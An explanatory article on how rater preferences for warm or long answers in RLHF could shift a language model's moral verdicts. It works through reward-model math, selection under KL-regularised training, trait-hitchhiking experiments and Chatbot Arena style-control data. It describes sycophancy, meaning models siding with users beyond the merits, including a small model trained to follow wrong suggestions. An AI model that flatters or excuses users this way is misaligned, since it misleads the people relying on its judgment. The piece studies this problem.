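# How rater preferences for style could shift an AI model's moral positions

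## What would it mean for a style preference to change a moral verdict?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude get much of their style from training on comparisons. Developers show a person, or another model, two answers to the same prompt, record which one the rater picks, and train the model to produce more answers like it. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as tact or clarity. People also ask these models moral questions, and each answer has both a style and a position. If answers in a style that raters like also tend to take a particular position, training for the style might make the model take that position more often, even though no rater or developer chose it.

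Suppose a user writes that a close friend got married last month in another city. The user had accepted the invitation but felt worn out after a hard stretch at work and cancelled by text the day before. The friend has been distant since. The user asks whether it was wrong to miss the wedding.

One possible answer is short and warm. It opens with sympathy for the user's hard month and says they were not wrong to stay home, since they were exhausted and let the friend know. Another is longer and cooler. It notes that the user had made a promise, that the friend had paid for the place, and that the user texted late, and it concludes that the user was wrong and owes an apology.

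A rater who picks the warm answer may believe that the user did nothing wrong, or may have no view about weddings and simply like the kinder reply. The recorded choice is the same either way. A rater who likes thoroughness might pick the cool answer with just as little thought about the ethics, so we can't tell in advance which way style preferences would move a model's verdicts.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

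Records of such choices are called preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common ways of collecting them. A paid labeler reads two answers side by side and marks a preference on a scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but still reduced each mark to a simple choice between the two answers before training on it. Companies also occasionally ask users to pick between two replies, and in many open datasets a language model makes the choice. The chosen answer may be incorrect or poor, since it only has to be preferred to the other one.

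The labels are people's judgments rather than an answer key. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as made under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and notes that two reasonable labelers may disagree. They might disagree, for example, about how strongly accepting an invitation obliges a tired guest to attend.

The next step turns choices into scores. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that assigns a single number, r, to an answer given its prompt. Developers most often fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. For two answers a and b,

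P(rater chooses a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the warm and cool wedding answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks the warm one is 0.5. If the warm answer scores one point higher, that chance rises to about 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, to about 0.88.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and it adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. If the warm answer scores one point higher, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater chose the warm answer and about 1.31 if the rater chose the cool one. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores,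 so adding ten points to both changes no prediction, and a score on its own doesn't measure how good an answer is.

The formula does not include the rater's reasons. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater uses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can be impossible to tell apart from one that matters. If most of the warm answers in a dataset also clear the user of blame, a reward model that scores warmth will predict much the same choices as one that scores clearing the user.

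The last step trains the chat model itself, which researchers call the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from the reference policy, the model as it was before this step.

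Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the approach at OpenAI with a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, fitted a reward model to the contractors' rankings of outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels. In that final stage, the reward model scored answers that none of the contractors had read. It still applied any patterns it had learned from their choices, intended or not.

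Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with each measured against the reference policy. The change in an answer's log-probability from the reference policy serves as its reward, so DPO has the same objective as training with a reward model and uses the same choices.

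Preference training is only one way developers now shape a model. For mathematics and code, they can often reward answers that a program has checked. No program can check whether the user should have gone to the wedding, so the training signal for questions like this has to come from somebody's preference or from a model that applies written criteria.

### Style, stance, verdict and endorsement

Style is how an answer is written, including its length, formatting and warmth, how confident it sounds, and how much it hedges. Stance is the moral or political position an answer takes or implies. A verdict is the explicit judgment a model gives when someone asks who or what is right or wrong. Endorsement is an open-ended answer's approval of what the user did, whether or not the answer states a verdict.

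In principle any style can go with any stance, and the wedding question has at least four answers.

| | Warm | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Not wrong | "You sound drained, and I'm sorry it has been so hard. You weren't wrong to stay home." | "You were not wrong. Accepting an invitation does not oblige you to travel when exhausted." |
| Wrong | "I can see how worn out you were, and how much she matters to you. I do think you were wrong to cancel so late." | "You were wrong. You had accepted, and you cancelled the day before." |

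Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, draw a similar grid for a user who likes a poem and asks whether the model likes it too. They call the combination of warmth and disagreement "receptive independence", meaning that the model engages with the user's view but keeps its own judgment. The warm "wrong" answer in the table is an example.

Style and verdict are harder to separate in real answers. "Anyone would have been exhausted" comforts the user but also offers an excuse. Hedging can weaken a verdict gradually. "You were wrong to cancel" can soften into "you could perhaps have told her sooner", and then into "these things are never simple", and it is hard to say when the change of tone became the loss of a verdict. Shortening an answer can also change its content. The cool answer is long because it works through the friend's side of the story, so trimming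 it to the length of the warm one would remove some of the argument. This fits Lambert's remark that style is "intertwined with what the information is".

Sycophancy, meaning siding with the user's beliefs or conduct more than the merits warrant, can be a matter of style or of substance. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) list it as one of five features of model-written text, along with length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. Their sample answer praises a user's "insightful question" about exercise without changing the facts, which is a matter of style. But they also test the feature on prompts that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and agreeing with such a prompt means taking a stance.

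A workable test is to change the feature and ask whether a careful reader would still report the same verdict. Isley and colleagues do something close to this by having a model rewrite human comments to sound more receptive while keeping each comment's original judgment. Signs of receptive disagreement include acknowledging the other person's view, hedging and looking for common ground, and Isley and colleagues warn that researchers count some of these behaviours as signs of sycophancy too. A high sycophancy score may therefore reflect a kind manner and no change of judgment.

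Endorsement needs to be handled separately because a reply can endorse an action without giving a verdict on it. For example, a reply might ignore the question of wrongdoing and just draft a cheerful message to the friend about how much the user needed the rest. The judging instructions in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) classify advice as challenging the user's action, affirming it outright, affirming it implicitly by building on it, or staying neutral. The cheerful draft affirms implicitly, so it would not count toward that paper's endorsement rate, which is outright affirmations divided by the total of outright affirmations and challenges. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also counts only explicit affirmation, a deliberately conservative choice. Lamparth and colleagues use posts from a Reddit forum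 where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They label each case for whether the model judges the poster not at fault and, separately, for whether its open-ended answer endorses the poster, and the two labels can disagree.

### What the route needs

For a preference about style to end up changing a moral verdict, four things have to hold.

1. Raters, or the reward model fitted to their choices, favour a style. Given two answers that both call the user wrong, they pick the warmer one more often than not.
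2. That style goes with a stance. Among the answers that raters compare, or among those the policy itself produces, warm answers clear the user more often than cool answers do. Without this style-stance correlation, a taste for warmth has no moral direction.
3. Training carries the stance along. A policy could learn warmth and keep its old judgment, replacing the cool "wrong" with the warm "wrong". The route requires that at least some of the movement goes to the warm "not wrong" instead.
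4. The shift shows in verdicts and not only in tone. Asked for a plain judgment on the wedding, the trained model answers "not wrong" more often than the reference policy did.

Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the next. An experiment could establish that raters prefer warmth without showing that any verdict changes. Each condition can also hold to a greater or lesser degree. If a correlation is slight and training only partly transmits it, the shift would be small, perhaps too small to notice in any single conversation. How training could shift a stance along with style depends on what the reward model has learned and which answers the policy already tends to give.

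The condition about verdicts is probably the easiest to overlook. A model might still answer "wrong" when a researcher asks for one word, while its open-ended advice shifts towards cheerful drafts and reassurance. That would be a change in endorsement with no change in verdict. It would still matter to users, most of whom ask for advice rather than a one-word ruling, but showing it would require different evidence.

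### Other ways to acquire the same stance

If a model readily excuses missed weddings, raters' style preferences are only one possible explanation. At least three others would fit the same behaviour, and they can operate together.

Raters may prefer the stance itself. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to broader human values. If that group thinks an exhausted guest may stay at home, the reward model will give high scores to answers that excuse the guest because the raters prefer that verdict. Their reasons may be poor. Lambert mentions as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since people may favour replies that take their side. But this is still a preference for the position, so it should persist when both answers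 are equally warm and equally long.

The pretrained model may already lean that way, having absorbed a lenient view of tired guests from human writing. In that case, the reference policy would excuse the user about as often as the trained model does. Pretraining can also contribute indirectly. If sympathetic writing tends to be forgiving, the model may start out with a correlation between warmth and acquittal but no overall lean. A later reward for warmth could then make it excuse the user more often.

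Finally, the developer's written rules may ask for the stance. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both describe how the companies' models should behave. In constitutional AI, a model compares two answers using a written principle, and its choices become preference data. A principle about respecting people's right to decide how they spend their time would favour the answer that clears the user, and someone would have chosen that principle. But a rule that only asks the model to be warm supplies a style preference in place of the raters' own, and whether any verdict follows from it depends on the other three conditions.

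## How can rewarding style change which position a model takes?

A preference for style can change a model's positions through the reward model or through the policy. In proxy learning, the reward model gives weight to an answer's position because position predicted the style that raters chose. It then scores a warm "you weren't wrong" above an equally warm "you were wrong", even though no rater cared about the difference. In selection, the policy can shift towards telling users they weren't wrong even if the reward model scores those two answers equally. This happens because most of the policy's warm answers say the user wasn't wrong, and training makes warm answers more common.

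In this example, which uses made-up numbers, stance A is "not wrong" and stance B is "wrong". Suppose raters care only about warmth, so an answer's utility to them equals its warmth, s. Within each stance, s has a variance of 1, and A answers are on average 0.4 units warmer than B answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater comparing two answers that differ by 0.4 picks the warmer one about 60% of the time. We would have to measure real answers to learn the size and direction of the gap.

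### Proxy learning

The reward model has to predict choices that depend only on an answer's warmth, s, using the features of the answer it can measure. If we simplify by treating the fitting as ordinary regression rather than logistic regression, the best score for an answer is its expected warmth given those features.

If the reward model measures warmth perfectly, the best score is r = s. Stance gets no weight because it can't improve a prediction that already uses the exact warmth.

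If the reward model detects only an answer's stance and not its warmth, the best it can do is credit each answer with the average warmth for its stance. Those averages differ by 0.4, so every A answer gets a bonus of 0.4, including the cold ones.

The case in between is probably the most realistic. Suppose the reward model measures m = s + e, where e is noise with an average of zero, unrelated to warmth or stance. Write v for the variance of warmth within a stance, v_e for the variance of the noise, and μ for the average warmth of answers with the stance in question. The best estimate of an answer's warmth pulls the noisy measurement part of the way back towards that average:

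expected s = μ + λ(m − μ) = λm + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = v / (v + v_e).

When an A answer and a B answer have the same measured warmth, the λm terms cancel and A scores higher by (1 − λ) × 0.4. If the noise is as large as the within-stance variance, λ is one half and A's bonus is 0.2. In effect, the reward model treats a lukewarm acquittal as probably a bit warmer than measured, because acquittals usually are. The same expression covers the other two cases, perfect measurement (λ = 1) and no measurement (λ = 0).

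Restoring the logistic function shrinks the bonuses of 0.4 and 0.2 a little and leaves the zero unchanged. Warmth that the reward model can't measure makes the raters' choices look more random, which shrinks all the weights in a logistic fit. If raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, the bonus of 0.4 becomes roughly 0.3 and the bonus of 0.2 becomes roughly 0.17.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove the bonus, because it improves the reward model's predictions given what the model can measure. More generally, preference data fit many reward functions equally well, and Lamparth and colleagues note that this problem does not depend on sample size. Better measurement would shrink the bonus, to below 0.04 if the noise had only a tenth of the variance of warmth. Answer length is easy to measure, so it probably doesn't cause much proxy learning. Warmth and tact are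 more likely to cause it, because no simple count captures them.

Lamparth and colleagues define linear reliance, which expresses the bonus in terms an auditor could estimate. It is the set of coefficients from regressing a reward on a list of features, over a chosen set of answers. For the noisy reward model above, the reliance is 0.5 on true warmth and 0.2 on stance. The auditor also needs a good measure of warmth. If that measure were as noisy as the reward model's, the auditor would find a stance coefficient of 0.2 even in a reward model that scored warmth perfectly and gave stance no weight.

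### Selection

Selection needs no flaw in the reward model. Suppose the reward is exactly s, and consider what training does to the policy. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The number β sets the price of moving. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy that maximises this objective is

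π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of the policy from π*. Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it is smallest, at zero, when the policy equals π*.

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). If one answer is one unit warmer than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.25. Two equally warm answers keep their old ratio whatever their stances, but the total share of answers taking position A can still change, because more of the warm answers take that position.

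For a small amount of training pressure (a large β), the size of the change has a simple form. Let a be 1 for an A answer and 0 for a B answer, and write E for an average over the reference policy's answers. The new share of A is E[a·exp(r/β)] / E[exp(r/β)]. Replacing exp(r/β) with its first-order approximation, 1 + r/β, gives

new share ≈ (E[a] + E[a·r]/β) / (1 + E[r]/β) ≈ E[a] + (E[a·r] − E[a]·E[r])/β.

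The last bracket is the covariance of stance and reward, so the change in stance is approximately Cov(a, r)/β. If stance and reward are uncorrelated among the policy's answers, the first-order change is zero.

In the example, suppose half the reference policy's answers take A, and average warmth is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so A's share is predicted to rise from 0.50 to 0.60 at β = 1. The share can be calculated exactly if warmth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each stance. The average of exp(s/β) is then exp(μ/β + 1/(2β²)), where μ is the stance's average warmth. The variance term cancels because it is the same for both stances, so training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4/β). A's share becomes about 0.60 at β = 1, 0.83 at β = 0.25 and 0.98 at β = 0.1.

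These figures depend on warmth having equal variances and normal tails. If A answers have the same average warmth as before but a standard deviation of 0.9, against 1.1 for B, the log odds of A change by 0.4/β − 0.2/β². Stronger training increasingly favors the warmest answers, which come mostly from B because its warmth varies more. As β falls, A therefore gains slightly at first and then almost disappears.

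Real styles may also have an upper limit. Suppose an answer can only be warm (a reward of 1) or cool (0), and that 70% of A answers and 30% of B answers are warm. The difference in average reward is again 0.4. Once training has removed every cool answer, A's share of answers can't rise above 70%, which is its share of the warm ones.

| β | Covariance estimate | Normal, equal variances | Normal, A less varied | Warm or cool only |
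|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 (impossible) | 0.98 | below 0.01 | 0.70 |

The models give roughly similar results under light training but completely different ones under heavy training. The 0.98 in particular is more a result of assuming normal curves than a forecast. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's answers would be about ten standard deviations warmer than the reference policy's, and no reference policy would produce answers that warm in practice.

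Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so a value of β is informative only alongside the spread of the scores. They used a β of 0.02 in one of their training runs but stopped it after 600 steps, when the policy may not have reached its optimum.

The correlation also has to hold among answers to the same prompt, because the formula only moves probability between those answers. Suppose a model responds warmly to people with small failings and acquits them, and responds coolly to people with serious failings and blames them. Suppose also that its warmth and its verdict are unrelated among its answers to any single prompt. Warmth and acquittal would then be strongly correlated across all prompts, but the optimal policy would still give each verdict as often as before.

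A real policy is a neural network, though, and doesn't adjust each answer separately. It might learn to write more warmly in general while barely changing its verdicts. Or it might have a general habit of taking the user's side that produces both the warm tone and verdicts in the user's favour, in which case rewarding the tone strengthens the habit. According to Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, how far a pattern of thinking spreads during training depends on how likely it was beforehand and how much the behaviour it leads to causes the pattern to be selected. A habit of siding with the user would cause its own selection if it made answers warmer, but a verdict with no influence on tone would not.

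### The Price equation

The KL formula describes the result of training if it reaches its optimum. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how each training step affects any trait that can be scored in a model's answers. The paper calls a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common, by shifting probability between answers that have it and answers that lack it.

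Their derivation takes a few lines. Let T be the average trait score over the model's prompts and answers, and let a be the score of one answer, which could be the stance indicator used above. Let w be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Averaged over the old policy's answers, w equals 1. If the update also changes the score itself from a to a + Δa, then

change in T = E[w(a + Δa)] − E[a]
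= E[w·a] − E[w]·E[a] + E[w·Δa]
= Cov(w, a) + E[w·Δa].

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. The covariance is the selection term. The remaining term, for transmission, covers changes in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for a stance, because an answer that clears the user of blame does so whichever version of the model wrote it.

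The earlier covariance formula follows from the Price equation. Under light training towards the KL optimum, w is approximately 1 + (r − E[r])/β, and substituting this into Cov(w, a) gives Cov(r, a)/β. The Price equation is more general because w includes all the effects of the update, even those that spilled over from other prompts. But nobody can calculate w until the update has happened, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting tool and not a forecast.

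The researchers first ran it on a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. The "policy" was a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, all equally likely at the start. Each answer had a hidden quality drawn from a normal distribution, and its chance of a reward depended only on that quality. Some answers also had a trait, and the researchers varied how common it was and how strongly it correlated with quality, positively or negatively. They trained the table for 2,000 updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

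The reward rule was the same in every setting. The trait spread when it went with high quality, declined when it went with low quality, and could not spread if no answer had it. The Price equation reproduced the curves almost perfectly, but this was guaranteed because the equation is an identity and the researchers could enumerate every answer. The direction of the change is more useful than the closeness of the fit. If quality stands for warmth and the trait for acquittal, the result is the selection described above. However, the simulation used a table, which has no general habits, so we can't infer from it whether a neural network would learn the warmth without the acquittal.

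### An experiment with arithmetic hints

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a suggestion, such as that another person had picked option D. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question, and the researchers ran every condition with three random seeds.

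The sycophancy test used 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. The score was how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it, minus how often it chose that same answer when the prompt suggested the other one. Subtracting separates the influence of the suggestion from ordinary mistakes.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. In the 10%, 25% and control conditions, suggestions had almost no influence by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so models in that condition had nothing to gain by agreeing. The Price estimate of the total change, averaged over seeds, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

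The result is most striking in the 50% condition, where always following the suggestion would have earned a reward on only half the questions, and doing the arithmetic would have earned it on all of them. Agreement was far from perfectly correlated with reward, yet the model deferred almost totally, probably because agreeing was easier for such a small model to learn in 100 updates.

The experiment is good evidence that a reward that doesn't score agreement can still produce it, but weaker evidence that rewarding style can change a model's moral stance. Following the suggestion was a way to get the answer right, so it earned reward directly, whereas saying "you weren't wrong" doesn't by itself make a reply warmer. The experiment also used one very small model, a checkable reward and no moral questions.

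A further test comes closer to a case where the trait doesn't itself help earn the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 of its internal features. They chose the features by their correlation with reward before training: five positive, five negative and five near zero. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, levelling off after three to five updates, while the near-zero features changed little. The correlation before training therefore indicated the direction of the change, but not its size.

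### Predicting which traits will spread

Forecasting the size of the change requires an assumption about how training converts scores into updates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the replicator equation from population genetics, which predicts a behaviour's growth from how common it is at the start and its mean advantage, meaning how far answers with that behaviour score above the others in their group. The developers fitted a single learning constant on one run. With that constant, the matching equation for reward predicted gains in each reward component across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The behaviour equation also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, using only measurements from before training.

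In the warmth example, the mean advantage of an A answer is about +0.2. GRPO usually divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of scores in its group. If the reward model scores warmer answers to a moral question only slightly higher, and nothing else separates the answers, this division can make the slight difference in scores change the policy about as much as a large one would.

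The effect also depends on how often the reference policy already took each stance. If only 5% of its answers took stance A, the same gap in warmth would raise A's share to 7% at β = 1 and to 21% at β = 0.25. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes a related rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model starts with influence what it learns in training. Two developers' models could therefore reach different verdicts after training with the same reward model, because their reference policies differed.

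*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces a framework for describing those pressures quantitatively, called trait selection decomposition, and tests it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. Arguments about such pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers check them against measurements. In the warmth example, one such argument would concern the range of tasks in training. If siding with the user went with a rewarded style in relationship advice, political discussion and feedback on poems, all of those tasks would reinforce the same habit, while only prompts about weddings would reinforce a view specific to weddings.

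### Telling proxy learning from selection

The trained policy's verdicts are not always enough to identify the mechanism that produced them. In the example, the average score of A answers exceeds that of B answers by 0.4 whether the reward model measures warmth perfectly, noisily or not at all. The three cases differ in how much of the 0.4 comes through warmth and how much is a bonus for stance. With normal distributions and equal variances, all three reward models raise A's share to 0.83 at β = 0.25.

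Balancing the preference data can remove a reward model's bonus for a stance, but a reward for warmth can still favour that stance. Suppose the developers add warm "wrong" answers and cool "not wrong" answers to the comparisons until both stances are equally warm on average. Stance then no longer predicts warmth, so the comparisons no longer train the reward model to give either stance a bonus. But the policy's own warm answers still lean towards "not wrong", so rewarding warmth still selects for that stance. If the developers instead leave the comparisons alone and start from a reference policy whose "wrong" and "not wrong" answers are equally warm, they stop this selection but leave any bonus in place.

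| How the reward model measures warmth | Stance bonus | A's share, no balancing | A's share, balanced comparisons | A's share, balanced reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| With noise | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Not at all | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

All the shares are for β = 0.25 and a starting share of 0.50. If the reward model still favoured A after careful balancing, even when the answers were equally warm, the most likely explanation would be that the raters preferred the stance itself.

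To cancel selection, a developer could instead change the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from answers that show an unwanted trait. If the reward measured warmth perfectly, a penalty of 0.4 on every A answer would hold A's share at one half. But the reward model would then score "you were wrong" higher than an equally warm "you weren't wrong", so keeping the policy's verdicts where they started would require a reward that favors one verdict.

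## Which styles do raters and reward models favour?

Proxy learning and selection both start with raters or reward models favouring a style. The largest public record of people's tastes in AI answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and it has since become a company called Arena, formerly LMArena.

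### Separating style from strength on Chatbot Arena

The leaderboard ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models, but it gives each model a single strength, β, instead of scoring each answer.

To estimate the strengths, the researchers turn each vote into a row of data with a column for every model. The row has +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the others. A logistic regression then finds the strengths that best predict the votes.

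A model could earn a high strength by being right more often or by writing in a style that voters like. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate the two by adding columns for style:

P(voter chooses A over B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

Here z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, and γ is the weight of that feature in voters' choices. The features are length and three kinds of markdown formatting (headers, bold text and lists). For length, the researchers first compute z as (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), where L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but about 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The researchers then normalise each feature so that the weights are comparable.

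This regression estimates a separate strength for each model, so γ mostly reflects how a model's results change when it writes longer or shorter answers than usual. The new β estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, read each conversation and put the chatbot's tone into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. The coefficients from both analyses were:

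| Feature | 2024, length and markdown | 2024, markdown only | 2025, with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.043 |
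| Very negative tone | – | – | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual with normalised data, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong opponent's wins about 56% of the time, and an answer two units longer wins about 62%. Voters do prefer longer answers, but any substantive reason to choose the shorter one could easily outweigh that preference.

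When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because long answers contain more lists. Omitting any other feature that affects ratings can distort the coefficients in the same way. None of these regressions includes the position an answer takes, so their style coefficients may partly reflect its effect.

Small coefficients still changed the rankings a lot because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal strengths. When LMSYS controlled for length and markdown, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Plain formatting seems to have lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank more than brevity did, since the model rose only to 14th with controls for length alone but to 8th with controls for markdown alone. After the 2025 analysis added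 controls for tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

### What the tone figures measure

Tone appears to matter much more in the raw win rates than in the regression coefficients. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these percentages aren't adjusted for the answer's length or which model wrote it, so if strong models also write cheerfully, some of the apparent effect of tone is due to their strength. Length and formatting also explain part of it. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.042 when the regression included only tone and emoji, and fell to 0.029 when length and markdown were added.

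Arena points out an odd result in the same data. Very negative answers beat neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative answers 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer harsh answers that do what they asked.

The tone labels also don't separate a reply's tone from whether it disagrees with the user. In LMArena's example of a very negative tone, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. A voter who disliked this reply might have disliked its bluntness or its rejection of the user's premise. The coefficients for negative tone are therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to a warm reply that tells them they are wrong.

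LMSYS and LMArena both describe their analyses as observational, so the style preferences they report may have other causes. For example, a model may write a longer answer because the question needs a worked explanation, and voters may choose that answer for the explanation rather than the length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem with loading time. Its leaderboard uses votes from people in the middle of ordinary chats and includes a term for how long each answer took to load. Users preferred the slower answers. Scale AI suggests that people subconsciously take the delay as a sign of thought, but accepts that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

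### The leaderboard today

Arena still uses style control, though newer models have replaced those in the 2024 and 2025 rankings. It publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard returned to the plain Bradley-Terry formula as its default, because style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from private chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so it added a term for each bias.

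LMArena announced in 2025 that it would soon extend sentiment control to every category, but its changelog, which runs from July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry for this change. Judging by the public record, the current style-controlled ranking corrects for length and formatting but not for warmth.

The coefficients also seem to have been steady. LMArena (2025) examined votes from April to July 2025 and found their distribution fairly stable. The coefficients may be different now, since both the models and the voters have changed.

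### Do other groups of people share these tastes?

Scale AI's users also prefer long answers. In its data, an answer wins 20% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens longer, and some of the remaining votes are ties. These are raw percentages for a very large gap, well over a thousand words, so they are compatible with the modest coefficient on Chatbot Arena. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat from 2nd to 1st. Scale AI's voters are also unrepresentative of the public, since nearly 89% have a degree and their median age is 31.

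French voters weigh style somewhat differently. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. It puts formatting, length and language into one ranking model and finds that many of their associations with votes overlap. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of votes. In LMSYS's main analysis, bold had the smallest coefficient of the four features. Some of the difference may come from the choice of features, since LMSYS's regression did not include vocabulary variety. *MedArena* (2026) applies the method to clinicians' votes on medical answers and adds a term for whether an answer contains citations.

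Votes on public websites are only a stand-in for the preference data that developers train on. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied one such dataset, HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released. It contains about 169,000 pairs of replies, and in each pair people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful reply. The chosen reply was longer by an average of about three words, or 16 characters, and in most pairs the two replies were nearly the same length.

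An average this close to zero could hide opposing preferences that cancel out. HH-RLHF includes many requests for harmful help, where the better reply may be a short refusal, alongside ordinary questions where people may want detail. Oprea and Bâra's other results suggest something like this, as they report that individual features have weak effects but combinations of features influence what a reward model learns. Their best reward model scored 0.74 on a standard measure of how well it separates chosen from rejected replies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the length of each reply as an input raised this to 0.77, and a toxicity score raised it to 0.80. Adding both, together with a marker for refusals and a measure of how closely the reply matched the prompt, raised it to 0.84. In this dataset, harmful language and relevance seem to matter more than length.

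### AI judges and the same correction

Many developers use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper and faster than collecting votes. In AlpacaEval, for example, a chatbot and a baseline model respond to the same fixed set of instructions. A judge model compares each pair of answers, and the chatbot's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Early versions favoured long answers, so a developer could raise a chatbot's score by making it wordier.

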